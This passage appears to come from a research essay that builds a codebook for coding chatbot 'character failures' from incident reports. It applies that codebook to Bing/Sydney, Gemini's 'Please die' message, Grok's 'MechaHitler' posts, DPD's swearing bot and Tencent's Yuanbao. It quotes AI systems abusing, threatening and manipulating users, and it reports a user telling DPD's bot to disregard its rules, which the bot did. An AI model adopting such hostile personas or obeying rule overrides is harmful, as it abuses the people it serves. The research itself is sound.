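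People who agreed that Bing had a character still disagreed about what it was like. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* quotes a description by Janus, a well-known observer of language models, but objects that the description is too judgmental. It includes a psychiatric diagnosis and the phrase "brimming with indignation and fear". Coders who had to name a temperament would disagree in the same way. They are more likely to agree if they quote the grievance and the later reply that builds on it. They should also judge coherence within a single conversation, and treat similar behaviour with other users as recurrence.

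### Loving and despairing characters

Hostility is one of several attitudes an assistant shouldn't have. Bing also declared love for a user. The drifting models in Lu and colleagues' case studies were too devoted, and the rubric in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* counts collapsing into distress and lashing out equally as losses of composure. Suppose a chatbot begs a user not to leave, returns to the subject when the user asks about train times, and later says the question about trains proved the user was planning to go. Its attitude has a target and an aim, and its replies build on one another, but a codebook that required hostility for every character failure would miss this case.

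One advantage of requiring hostility is that any contempt for the user is out of character for nearly every chatbot. Assistants are supposed to be warm, so excessive warmth differs from the intended character only by degree, and coders would have to decide how much praise or affection is too much. Without this requirement, the criteria would also cover ordinary flattery, which can be coherent when a chatbot consistently expresses approval, tries to please the user, and builds on its earlier compliments.

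It is probably best to require hostility for this marker but not for a character failure, since a loving or despairing character can still show the markers for lasting stance and identity claims. Coders should use the same features to identify other coherent attitudes, and record them in a separate column if they involve something an assistant plainly shouldn't express, such as jealousy or a plea not to leave.

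### A proposed rule

The coder first sets aside replies that are offensive only about third parties, replies in which the chatbot speaks for someone else, and friendly but harmful advice. For the remaining replies, the coder quotes the grievance or aim, quotes a later reply that builds on it, and records who was hostile first.

- **Present:** at least two replies are hostile toward the user and share a grievance or aim, and a later one builds on an earlier one. If the user was hostile first, the chatbot's hostility must also have continued after the user became civil, or have drawn on some other grievance.
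- **Absent:** the record contains the chatbot's replies, including at least one after the first hostile reply, and they do not meet that standard. A record with no hostility toward the user also counts as absent.
- **Not determinable:** the record stops at the first hostile reply, paraphrases the replies too loosely to identify a grievance, or leaves out the user's messages.

The coder treats elicited hostility in the same way as an elicited stance, claim or name.

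| Case | Shared grievance or aim | Later replies build | Hostile first | Coherent hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, unrelated insults | no | no | chatbot | absent |
| Train, the correction | yes (the correction, an apology) | yes | chatbot | present |
| Dinner plan | no | no | chatbot | absent |
| Harrow | yes (she is wasting its time) | yes (it returns to the letter) | chatbot | present |
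| Harrow, window closed after the sixth reply | not determinable | not determinable | chatbot | not determinable |
| ChatGPT in the Lancaster study | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | absent (lines for other speakers) |

Coders are again most likely to dispute the dinner plan row. The chatbot kept its stance, but it complained about the man's schooling and then about wasted food without connecting the two. When it finally told him that he hadn't earned politeness, it may have been summing up both complaints or simply insulting him a third time. A coder who can't quote words that refer back to the earlier complaints should mark the hostility as not coherent.

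## How should the markers be combined, and how do they sort known cases?

Harrow shows all four markers and the single insult over the cover letter shows none, so nearly any rule for combining them would sort those two cases correctly. The choice of rule matters for conversations that show one, two or three markers. Four rules seem worth comparing.

- **Any one:** a single marker is enough to call the case a character failure.
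- **All four:** every marker has to be present.
- **At least two:** any two will do, but an identity claim and a new name that first appear in the same reply count as one.
- **Persistence plus one:** the case needs a lasting stance and at least one of the other three markers.

Coders will often have to code a marker as not determinable, so each rule needs three possible results. The result is "yes" if the markers coded as present are enough to satisfy the rule, "no" if the rule would fail even if every undetermined marker were present, and "undetermined" otherwise. Elicited markers initially count as absent.

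### What each rule gets wrong

The any-one rule would classify the dinner plan as a character failure, although that chatbot became polite as soon as the man asked about the clocks. It would also include Grok 4, which gave "MechaHitler" as its surname after searching the web, although there was no hostile character to remove. Willison (2025) reports that xAI dealt with this by instructing the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

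The all-four rule errs in the other direction, by missing character failures. It excludes the chatbot that resented being corrected about the train, because that chatbot never renamed itself or claimed to be anything but an assistant. It also excludes Copilot's cruel replies to the user who had asked it to avoid emojis, because Copilot wrote them under its ordinary name. If only 30 percent of character failures involve a new name, as in the earlier invented example about reporters, the rule misses the other 70 percent.

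The at-least-two rule counts very short episodes as character failures. Suppose a chatbot claims in one reply that its helpfulness is an act, signs the next reply "Vesper", and goes back to the user's spreadsheet when told to stop. It meets the rule because it showed two markers in two replies. The persistence-plus-one rule excludes this case because the chatbot returned to its usual character at the first objection. That is probably the better result, though a real change can be brief.

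The persistence-plus-one rule also makes mistakes. It misses the chatbot that begged a user not to leave, which had a lasting attitude but no new name, identity claim or hostility. Coders could fix this by counting an entry in the separate column for other coherent attitudes as the additional marker.

The rule can also be too broad. Fortune reports that in February 2023 Bing's chatbot told testers the year was 2022 and, when they tried to correct it, told them to change their attitude. If such an argument continued through several objections, it would show both a lasting stance and coherent hostility, with the correction as the grievance, even though a mistaken belief about the date might explain most of it. The two markers also overlap here, since each requires a second hostile reply and the same reply can satisfy both.

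### Two markers can be one piece of evidence

Some invented numbers show how much this overlap matters. Take 1,000 conversations that each contain a hostile or bizarre reply. In 100 of them the chatbot's character has changed and in 900 it has not, so the odds of a changed character start at 1 to 9. A lasting stance appears in 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, which multiplies the odds by 4. An identity claim appears in 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, which multiplies them by 6. If the two markers are independent within each group,

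odds = (1 / 9) × 4 × 6 = 24 / 9, or a probability of about 73 percent.

But the markers may appear together for reasons unrelated to a changed character. A user who spends an hour asking about a chatbot's secret wishes makes an identity claim more likely and also gives the model a lot of strange text to continue. Suppose that among the conversations with a lasting stance, 65 percent of those with a changed character contain an identity claim, as do 40 percent of the others. Once the coder knows that the stance lasted, the claim multiplies the odds by only 0.65 / 0.40, or 1.625:

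odds = (1 / 9) × 4 × 1.625 = 6.5 / 9, or about 42 percent.

Counting gives the same result. A lasting stance appears in 80 conversations with a changed character and 180 without. An identity claim also appears in 52 of the 80 and 72 of the 180, so 52 of the 124 conversations with both markers, or 42 percent, have a changed character. A coder who multiplied the two factors as if they were independent would call the case a probable character failure when it probably isn't one.

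Overlap also reduces the benefit of requiring both markers. With these numbers, accepting either marker finds 88 of the 100 changed characters, and 31 percent of the conversations selected contain one. Requiring both finds only 52 and raises that share to 42 percent. If the markers were independent, requiring both would raise it from 27 to 73 percent. Nobody has measured the real figures for any of the four markers, so requiring more of them may not make a rule much more accurate.

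### Five documented cases

The cases below include four well-known ones and one from 2026. They vary in how much of the conversation became public, from a nearly complete transcript to a few quoted lines.

#### Bing Chat, February 2023

*How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reproduces Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing's chatbot and the hidden instructions that preceded it. The instructions called the chatbot Sydney but required it to identify as "Bing Search" and not disclose the name Sydney. Roose already knew the name from press reports and typed it in his third message.

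For a while the chatbot was cheerful and said it wouldn't change any of its rules. Roose then asked about its "shadow self" and told it to be as unfiltered as possible. It listed dark wishes but said this was an experiment and not its real self. A safety system twice removed a list of destructive acts, and the chatbot asked to change the subject. When Roose urged it to continue, it called him manipulative and cruel. He questioned this, and it accused him of exploiting it and told him to go away. He apologised, then it did too, and they moved on to its favourite Microsoft employees.

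The chatbot later adopted the stance that lasted, which was affection for Roose. When he asked for a secret, it replied that it was Sydney, not Bing, and that it loved him. He objected repeatedly. He also asked about its new responsibilities in a search engine, its favourite science-fiction film and the programming languages it knew, but each time it returned to the subject of love. When he asked for help buying a rake, it finally gave ordinary shopping advice, but two messages later it was again telling him that it wanted his love.

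Under the proposed rules, the lasting stance is present. The identity claim is also present, because Roose had asked for a secret but hadn't suggested that the chatbot was not Bing. The name counts as elicited because Roose used it first. Coherent hostility is harder to judge. The two angry replies share a grievance, Roose's persistence, and the second builds on the first. But the chatbot had twice asked to drop the subject, and a coder could reasonably read the replies as overwrought attempts to set a boundary. Since the replies also insult him, coding the hostility as present seems slightly better.

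Roose and McGregor disagree about how much of this the user caused. In The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), Roose writes that the declaration of love came "out of nowhere". McGregor compares the chatbot to an improvising comedian who accepts whatever a partner proposes and adds to it. In his account, Microsoft's instructions created Sydney and Roose's questions turned it dark. This explains the wishes, which Roose had asked for, better than the love, since the chatbot kept returning to love when he proposed talking about films and programming languages.

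Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it limited the chatbot to five replies in a row, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 477*. Such a limit addresses the conversation as a whole and would not prevent an insult in the first reply.

#### Gemini, November 2024

Gemini told Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student from Michigan, to die. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* describes the chat log that Reddy's side made public. Gemini answered normally for about 20 questions. Then, after a question about children raised by grandparents and the problems of older adults, it wrote a message "for you, human" that called Reddy a burden on society and a stain on the universe and ended "Please die. Please."

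CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes Google's explanation that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses". Some Reddit users suspected that hidden manipulation had produced the message. Reddy denied doing anything to provoke it, and Google didn't answer specific questions about whether manipulation was possible.

The message contains no new name. It also makes no identity claim, since addressing someone as "human" only implies that the speaker is not human, which is true. Neither report describes a further reply to Reddy, so a coder cannot tell whether the stance lasted or whether later replies would have built on it.

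Other people continued the conversation from the shared link. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* (2024) describes screenshots in which someone answered "But I don't want to", and a draft reply said that the user's death would be best for everyone. Gemini eventually gave a crisis-support message instead. If a coder counts this continuation as part of the case, both undetermined markers would be present, because the stance persisted after an objection and the later reply had the same aim as the first.

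That seems too generous. A different person was writing, and the original threat was still in the text the model had to continue. One user found that the hostile replies came often when a message ended with a stray space, and that switching accounts or waiting a little stopped them. This sounds more like a technical fault than a settled attitude. The continuation belongs in a note, and the two markers should stay undetermined for Reddy's conversation.

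#### Grok, July 2025

Grok's "MechaHitler" posts were public replies on X, spread across many threads. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI released an update that was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. During that time Grok praised Hitler and attacked people with Jewish surnames. PolitiFact notes that some of these posts followed one from a troll account, named Cindy Steinberg, that called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists".

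Grok kept its stance when criticized. According to NPR, it answered users who objected to its antisemitism with lines such as "truth ain't always comfy". NPR quotes the lines without the full threads, so "present" is less certain here than in Bing's case. Coherent hostility toward the user is absent from the reported posts, because Grok aimed its hostility at third parties, including a woman it claimed to have identified from a video, and not at the users it was answering.

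Know Your Meme's *MechaHitler (Grok)*, an entry still under review on a site that documents internet jokes, reports that most of the posts using the name "MechaHitler" were replies to one user's joke that Elon Musk had "made MechaHitler". The user supplied the name but did not ask Grok to adopt it. Grok later called its use of the name "pure satire", but a chatbot's later comment is poor evidence of why it wrote something. We cannot tell whether Grok also made separate claims about what it was, because the reports mostly quote the name and many of the posts are gone.

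#### The DPD support bot, January 2024

Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, wanted the delivery company DPD to find a missing parcel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that DPD's chatbot failed to connect Beauchamp with a person, so Beauchamp asked it for a joke and then for a poem about the company's failings. The poem ended with everyone celebrating the chatbot's shutdown.

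*RealHarm*, a collection of chatbot failures by Lejeune, Liu and colleagues, includes several of Beauchamp's messages. One asked the chatbot to recommend better firms and be "over the top in your hatred of DPD". Another told it to swear in future answers and disregard any rules. The chatbot had just said it was not allowed to swear, but it swore as it agreed and promised to be as helpful as possible.

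Beauchamp's post on X said that the chatbot "swore at me". The transcript shows it swearing while enthusiastically agreeing to his request to swear, so it was still acting as a compliant assistant. It claimed no new identity, and Beauchamp had asked for the contempt it expressed for DPD. DPD blamed an error after a system update, which may explain why the chatbot complied so easily but doesn't change what he asked for. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) attributes the swearing to the update and mentions that Beauchamp "tested the bot's limits", but omits his request to swear.

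#### Tencent's Yuanbao, January 2026

In early January 2026 a user called Jianghan asked Yuanbao, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Tencent, to debug and change some code. In one reply, translated by EyeShenzhen (2026), Yuanbao called the user annoying, complained of wasted time and ended with "Get lost now!" The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) adds that Yuanbao asked whether Jianghan couldn't do the debugging alone, and that it insulted Jianghan twice within two hours. Tencent checked its log, confirmed that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply, and called the episode a low-probability anomaly.

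This is good evidence against elicitation, because Tencent had seen the log and would have had an interest in blaming the user. But the reports leave out what Jianghan wrote between the insults and whether both came in one conversation. The insults sound related, since both express annoyance at being asked for help. Without the order and the surrounding messages, a coder cannot tell whether one built on the other.

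More insults appeared elsewhere. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) mentions screenshots from multiple users. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that the next month, a man in Xi'an revised a New Year's greeting image several times and then received an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. Tencent blamed abnormal output in multi-turn conversations. These reports suggest a recurring fault, but they don't show that any single conversation contained a lasting character.

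### Running the rules

Each cell in the next table gives the code and the main source for it.

| Case | Lasting stance | Identity claim | New name | Coherent hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | present; McGregor | present; McGregor | present, elicited; McGregor | present, debatable; McGregor |
| Gemini | not determinable; PC Gamer | absent; CBS News | absent; CBS News | not determinable; CBS News |
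| Grok | present; NPR | not determinable; NPR | present, elicited; Know Your Meme | absent; NPR |
| DPD | not determinable, elicited; Lejeune and colleagues | absent; Lejeune and colleagues | absent; Quiroz-Gutierrez | absent; Lejeune and colleagues |
| Yuanbao | not determinable; The Star | absent; EyeShenzhen | absent; EyeShenzhen | not determinable; The Star |

The four rules then give these results. Where counting elicited markers would change the result, the new one follows the arrow.

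| Case | Any one | All four | At least two | Persistence plus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | yes | no → yes | yes | yes |
| Gemini | undetermined | no | undetermined | undetermined |
| Grok | yes | no | undetermined → yes | undetermined → yes |
| DPD | no → undetermined | no | no | no |
| Yuanbao | undetermined | no | undetermined | undetermined |

Requiring all four markers would leave the category almost empty. The rule rejects every case except possibly Bing's two-hour conversation, in which the chatbot renounced its identity and tried to end a marriage. That conversation passes only if a name that the user typed first counts toward a marker.

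The at-least-two and persistence-plus-one rules give the same results for these five cases. They differ only when a case has two markers but no lasting stance, like the chatbot that briefly signed itself Vesper, and none of the five fits that description. The any-one rule gives a different result only for Grok, which qualifies on its antisemitic stance alone.

Missing evidence changes more labels than the choice between these rules. If a coder accepts the few missing lines of the continued Gemini chat on the basis of one trade-press article about screenshots, that case goes from undetermined to yes under three of the four rules. The most debatable judgement about Bing is whether its hostility was boundary-setting, but coding it that way changes none of the results as long as elicited markers are left out, because the lasting stance and the identity claim are enough by themselves.

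The five famous cases show how often each rule produces an answer, but not which rule is most accurate. Nobody has independently established which of them involved a changed character, and many people already have Bing's conversation in mind when they discuss the subject.

### What to do with elicited behaviour

Elicited markers are better left out, because *RealHarm* and similar collections contain many replies that users requested. In one exchange in *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of Grok's public replies on X, a user asks Grok to translate a politician's message of condolence in the manner of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with added curse words, and Grok complies. If such replies counted, the number of character failures would depend largely on how many people requested them for fun.

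But the yes-or-no judgement has to apply to each marker separately rather than to the whole case. Roose asked for Bing's dark wishes and supplied the name Sydney, but he did not ask for its declarations of love. Excluding the entire conversation would discard those declarations along with the wishes.

Even for one marker, the user's influence can fall somewhere between a direct request and none. In another *@GrokSet* exchange, a user swears at Grok while asking about a dead animal's feet in boiling water. Grok explains the science correctly in equally coarse language. The user never asked for that tone but plainly set it. Similarly, the joke about Musk supplied a name without a request to use it.

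Deployers' instructions create a harder problem. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that the update had brought back old instructions, including one to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. A coder could conclude that xAI had asked for the tone and count Grok's lasting stance as elicited, which would change the result under persistence plus one from undetermined to no. That result is hard to accept because xAI described the behaviour as a departure from what it intended.

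A deployer's instruction should therefore count as eliciting a character only if the deployer meant to produce that character, as the invented quiz company did with Grudge. If instructions produce something else by accident, the result is still a failure, and the coder can record the instructions as a cause when the company has described them.

All this favours a separate field for each marker over outright exclusion. Five values would cover these cases:

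- **Requested:** a user asked for the behaviour, or a deployer intended it.
- **Supplied:** the user provided the name or claim without asking the chatbot to adopt it.
- **Invited:** the user raised the subject or set the tone, but the chatbot provided the content.
- **None found:** the available messages contain no such influence.
- **Not determinable:** the record leaves out what came before.

The standard count would leave out requested and supplied markers. It would include Bing's claim to be someone else, which counts as invited, but not the name. Researchers studying how easily users can push a chatbot out of character could add the excluded markers back, and would want to count DPD's bot. For a study of unprovoked failures, they could keep only markers coded "none found".

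A codebook that requires persistence and also excludes cases with any user encouragement may leave very few cases to count. Gemini and Yuanbao have the best claims to be unprovoked, but reports of both give only brief hostile passages. Bing produced the most developed character, but in a conversation where the user kept asking about it. Persistence and encouragement may occur together because a strange reply makes people curious enough to continue, or because their questions help to create the character.

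### Recording markers without a category

Coders could also record the four markers without deciding whether a case is a character failure. This might help people find cases of changed characters, however those cases are classified. For example, the description in the database record for Bing mentions an "unintended persona", but the record's automatic classification is "Overreliance and unsafe use", which would not help anyone searching for changed characters.

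Dropping the category would avoid arguments about where to put the threshold and false precision about cases like Gemini, for which "no new name, no identity claim, persistence unknown" is more useful than "undetermined". If researchers later find that a new name adds little once an identity claim is known, they could change how they use the columns without rereading every report.

Describing cases before classifying them has a precedent. Wang and colleagues filled in a sheet for each of their 695 incidents, with a summary, the setting, the people affected, what failed and the consequences, before assigning the incidents to kinds of breakdown. They then developed categories from a subset, merging some and splitting others as they compared cases. They still needed the categories because 695 descriptions don't show which breakdowns are common.

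The same would happen with markers. Four markers with three values each allow 81 combinations, not counting the elicitation field. A developer who wants to know whether character failures increased after an update has to group those combinations, and if the codebook provides no rule, each reader will invent one. Detailed coding can also suggest more information than the reports contain. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely documented the finer features of an AI system's setup consistently enough to code, so they reduced autonomy to two levels.

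Developers also still need the category when they choose a repair, a decision that the four columns inform but do not make.

It therefore makes sense to record the markers as data and compute the label from them. Persistence plus one is the best default of the four rules, because a single dramatic reply cannot satisfy it and it doesn't require a name. Anyone publishing a count should state the rule, say how they treated elicited markers, and report the number of undetermined cases separately. For these five cases, the count is one character failure, one that is not a character failure, and three that cannot be determined from the public record.

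## What do incident reports leave out that a coder would need?

Three of the five cases stayed undetermined because the public record lacks the lines that would settle them. The proposed rules require five kinds of information, and the AI Incident Database has a regular place for only one of them.

| What the coder needs | Why | Where the database keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the turns | lasting stance, coherent hostility | no field |
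| The user's messages | to tell whether any marker was elicited | no field |
| The deployer's instructions | identity claim, new name | no field (only the deployer's name) |
| The reply to an objection or a change of topic | lasting stance | no field |
| Whether other users saw the same | recurrence | variants and related incidents |

Some of this can still turn up in the news articles attached to a record, so a missing field doesn't always mean missing information.

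### What a database record holds

The database records publicly documented allegations without an independent judgment of whether they are true, according to the October 2026 version of Atherton and McGregor's guide. Editors summarize each case, usually in one paragraph of about 500 characters, covering the event, the AI system's part in it, the harm and any important response. Under the guide, they should leave out long lists of examples and most later developments.

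An editor following those rules might describe the Harrow conversation like this: "A chatbot reportedly insulted a user who had asked for help with a cover letter, then continued to abuse her while calling itself Harrow." The summary is fair and keeps the name, but it omits the user's objection and her change of topic. A coder with only this description would therefore have to mark the lasting stance as not determinable.

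The attached reports contain more, because submitters enter the complete text of each source and aren't allowed to paraphrase it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 4,743 reports for 962 incidents, about five per incident, with a range from 1 to 58. But a second report helps only if it quotes different lines, and coverage of the Gemini case mostly repeats the same message. If an article shows a chat only as a screenshot, the chat will probably be missing from the stored text unless someone types it out.

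The database's inclusion rules also skew its records toward repeated hostility, because "repeated harmful interaction" can qualify a bad reply as an incident. Estimates from these records of how often a chatbot's hostility persists will therefore be too high.

### When the summary supplies the conclusion

The description of Incident 477, the database's record of Bing Chat's behaviour in February 2023, is one sentence of fewer than 160 characters. According to it, early testers reported that in extended conversations Bing Chat tended to make up facts and "emulate emotions through an unintended persona". "Persona" implies that one consistent character lay behind the replies, and "unintended" implies that it wasn't the character Microsoft had specified. The codebook leaves both of these judgements to the coder.

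The sentence contains no quotation, no name and no user message. Without the words "through an unintended persona", it describes a chatbot that invents facts and imitates emotion in long chats, which isn't enough to code any of the four markers as present. A coder who read the full sentence would probably call the case a character failure. The transcript supports that answer, but the coder would have based it on the editor's wording.

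The title of the AI Incident Database record, however, suggests factual error: "Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users". The line for the companies involved lists OpenAI as the developer and Microsoft as the party harmed but leaves the deployer blank, so a coder could not learn from it whose instructions defined the intended character.

The phrase also appears in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 503*, about threats that Bing reportedly made against users, "sometimes as an unintended persona". The database's *Seth Lazar* page, which lists the incidents that harmed Lazar, dates this second record to 14 February 2023, the same day as the first. One editor could have borrowed the phrase from another, so the two records may not be independent observations. "Sometimes" also means that some threats came without the persona, but the record doesn't specify which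 ones.

The current guide tells editors to leave out technical claims that the sources don't establish and their own interpretation of intent. People could disagree about whether "unintended persona" would break that rule, since several of the attached articles describe something like a second character. A simple precaution is to give coders the source texts and hide the title and description until they have finished.

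### Summaries written by a model

According to the OECD, its monitor uses a language model to write a title, a summary and other details for each event when the event enters the monitor. The model works from three articles, which the monitor selects by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. The monitor continues to collect articles for four days, so a transcript published on the third day may be attached to the event but missing from its summary. The OECD does not verify the articles.

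The OECD's *AI Chatbots Implicated in Violent Attacks and Suicide in North America* (2026), an entry from March 2026, covers two chatbots in one summary. ChatGPT allegedly helped an 18-year-old in Canada plan a school shooting, and Google's Gemini reportedly fostered delusions in an American man who died by suicide. According to a machine-written explanation of the label, Gemini also developed a romantic relationship with the man. The explanation omits whether he had asked for a romantic partner, which would be the main question for a coder. It also describes Gemini's encouragement as alleged, but the next sentence treats Gemini's influence on his decision as established.

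The monitor's summaries of the DPD case and the Lancaster study also left out what the user had asked for, which made both chatbots look more hostile than they were. Two cases don't establish a tendency, but the monitor is meant to classify harm, and a user's request matters less for that than for judging character.

### What reporters quote

CBS News printed Gemini's threat to Vidhay Reddy in full and summed up the preceding conversation in one clause. Fortune's headline *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) goes on to quote the view that the chatbot "feels sad and scared". The headline gives readers impressions of a character before they see any of the chatbot's replies.

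Newspapers understandably leave out routine replies, such as one that shortens a cover letter as requested, but a coder needs them. They show whether the hostility stopped, whether the chatbot kept using its usual name, and what the user was asking for at the time.

Suppose a chatbot gives 30 replies, of which the 4th, 15th and 27th are insults. If an article quotes the three insults one after another, they look like an unbroken run, although 21 ordinary replies came between the first and the last. If two of them happen to mention the user's spelling, the later one may even seem to continue the earlier complaint.

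Selective quotation also makes it much harder to show that a marker is absent than that it is present, because a chatbot may have used a new name, for instance, in lines the report didn't quote. This weakens some of the earlier codes. Yuanbao's "absent" for identity claim and new name is based on a few translated replies, so it means only that neither appears in what was published.

Some reporters keep more of the sequence. Fortune's (2024) account of the Copilot exchange about emojis includes the user's request, Copilot's apology for the first emoji, and the three more times it did the same. A coder can see that the request came first and that the apology didn't change Copilot's behavior. But the user had not answered the reporter's request for comment, and the account doesn't show whether anything earlier in the chat had influenced Copilot's replies.

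Striking cases are also more likely to be recorded at all. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database:

1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. A record of it exists and survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
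5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition.

Mengesha and colleagues say that biases at these stages multiply. Suppose that a dramatic threat has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the six stages and a slow slide into resentment has a 50 percent chance. The threat enters the database with probability 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, and the slide with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent, so the threat is about 17 times as likely to be recorded. One of their examples of a likely entry is a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a company statement.

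Allmendinger and colleagues note that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A small firm's chatbot that became hostile to its users in Portuguese could easily go unrecorded.

### How often is the conversation public?

RealHarm is the best collection of actual conversations. Lejeune and colleagues built it by reviewing over 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and major news sites. They accepted a case only if the exact conversation, or a significant part of it, was public and there was credible evidence that it was real. That evidence could be screenshots consistent with the system in question, for example, or confirmation from a reliable news organisation, the developer or a specialist publication. They kept 68 unsafe conversations and wrote a corrected version of each, making 136 examples.

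Each example in RealHarm lists the turns in order, with the speaker and the words. A coder would want this format, but many entries are short, and one query and one reply are enough for inclusion. In the entry for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, a user asks whether the Holocaust happened and Tay answers that it was made up. No one could judge from that exchange whether the stance lasted. RealHarm also gives the context of each conversation, but as a short description written by the researchers, such as "a helpful assistant", rather than the deployer's instructions.

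Of its ten hazard categories, "unsettling interaction" comes closest to character failure. It covers replies that create "a sense of unease, discomfort, or psychological distress for the user". These replies depart from expected professional conduct and may be overly emotional, erratic, aggressive or excessively personal, with examples including undue frustration, dramatic introspection and invasive comments. Because the category doesn't require persistence or a new identity, it includes both Harrow and the one-off insult. Coders could use it to find candidates, but they would then have to code those candidates again.

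The researchers' test of moderation tools gives some idea of how much seeing a whole conversation helps in detecting unsafe ones. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks messages one at a time, flagged 8 of the 68 unsafe conversations. GPT-4o, which received each whole conversation along with definitions of the hazards, flagged 61. The definitions probably account for part of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. But Lejeune and colleagues observe that some problems emerge from how messages interact and not from any single reply.

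The 68 cases out of 700 don't show that about one incident in ten has a transcript, because missing transcripts were only one reason for rejecting cases. The researchers also excluded systems that didn't work in text, chatbots with human operators, and failures that could not harm the company using the chatbot. Many incidents in the database involve cars or fake videos and have no conversation to publish. If 300 of the 700 had been chatbot cases, 68 would be 23 percent of them. If only 150 had been, 68 would be 45 percent. The paper doesn't report how many cases each criterion removed.

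The figure could also be too high for this purpose, because "significant portions" of a conversation may leave out the reply after an objection, and a single exchange always does. Lejeune and colleagues warn against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

Whether a log becomes public can depend on luck. TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* reports that Reddy's sister was present when Gemini sent its threat and posted the chat log on Reddit. The AI Incident Database editors then linked to the shared conversation in their notes. If Reddy had been alone and had closed the window, the record might have held only one quoted message.

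### Missing causes and missing conversations

Researchers have complained for years about thin incident records, usually because the records don't explain why a system failed. In *Why We Need to Know More* (2023), Turri and Dzombak compared the fields of three public databases and found that they concentrated on details such as sector and location but failed to capture critical information about causes, impacts and responses. They distinguish an incident's observable characteristics from its underlying factors, and argue that databases need to record more of the observable characteristics, including a system's inputs and outputs, before anyone can work out the underlying factors. In a 2026 talk, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri still listed getting from observable characteristics to causes as a challenge.

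The four markers require less than this. A coder needs only the words that appeared on a user's screen, not training data or model weights. At least one user therefore saw much of the missing information and may still have it. The main exception is the deployer's instructions.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator would want from the company: system prompts, user prompts, the model's responses, and details such as times and session identifiers. They point out that databases built from public sources contain none of these logs. The logs may not last, either. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies.

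*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that nobody can recover. The messages between Yuanbao's two insults were unavailable to outsiders when Tencent checked its log. If Tencent has since deleted the log and the user kept no copy, nobody can recover those messages.

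#### "Known" and "potential"

Paeth and colleagues also describe a way to record uncertainty. In the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which classifies the technical causes of incidents in the database, annotators label each entry "known" or "potential". They attach the passage they relied on and their reasoning so that others can later raise or lower the label.

Coders could use this distinction for the four markers. A marker would be known to be present if the coder can quote the chatbot's words, and potentially present if the coder has only someone's description of them. Bing's identity claim is potentially present based on the summary of Incident 477, and becomes known once the coder can quote it from the transcript.

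Coders may gradually come to treat "potential" as meaning "probably". To prevent this, they should use the word only as a note on markers they have coded as not determinable, and leave those markers out of the count. The note would still show where it is worth looking for the full conversation.

### Which markers can a report settle?

Coding the five documented cases gives a rough ranking. A marker counts as settled here if the coder could mark it present or absent, whether or not it was elicited.

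1. **New name:** settled in all five cases. One quoted line is enough to show it, though finding out who introduced the name takes more.
2. **Identity claim:** settled in four. The claim is easy to quote, but the coder also needs the question that came before it.
3. **Coherent hostility:** settled in three. It takes at least two replies in a known order, and the user's messages.
4. **Lasting stance:** settled in two. The record has to include a reply after an objection or a change of topic.

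The counts alone are weak support for this order, because neighbouring markers differ by only one case. A better reason to believe it is that coders need more of the conversation to judge each marker than to judge the one above it. The counts are probably also higher than they would be for ordinary incidents, because famous cases attract more reporting.

This is a problem for the persistence-plus-one rule, because persistence is the marker coders are least able to judge from reports. Collecting the missing lines would be better than switching to a rule that relies on names, since the count would then mostly reflect what reporters like to quote.

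### Three extra fields

Three additions to an incident record would do most of the work:

- **Conversation:** a link to the chat or a copy of it, marked as complete, partial or missing.
- **Before:** the user's message immediately before the first hostile or bizarre reply, word for word.
- **After:** the user's next message and the chatbot's answer, or a note that the conversation ended there.

An editor who has the complete conversation can skip the other two. All three would fit in the database's existing field for editor's notes, as the link to Gemini's conversation did. Chats can contain private details, so a copy may need to be redacted, as Ezell and colleagues suggest for logs.

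The "after" field would help even when it contains only "ended". Without it, when a record stops at the hostile reply, a coder can't tell whether the user ended the conversation or the reporter stopped quoting it. More reporting could supply the rest of the conversation only in the second case.

Other fields would add less. The database already records recurrence by linking similar incidents. Deployers' instructions would be valuable, but outsiders seldom see them, so that field would usually be empty.

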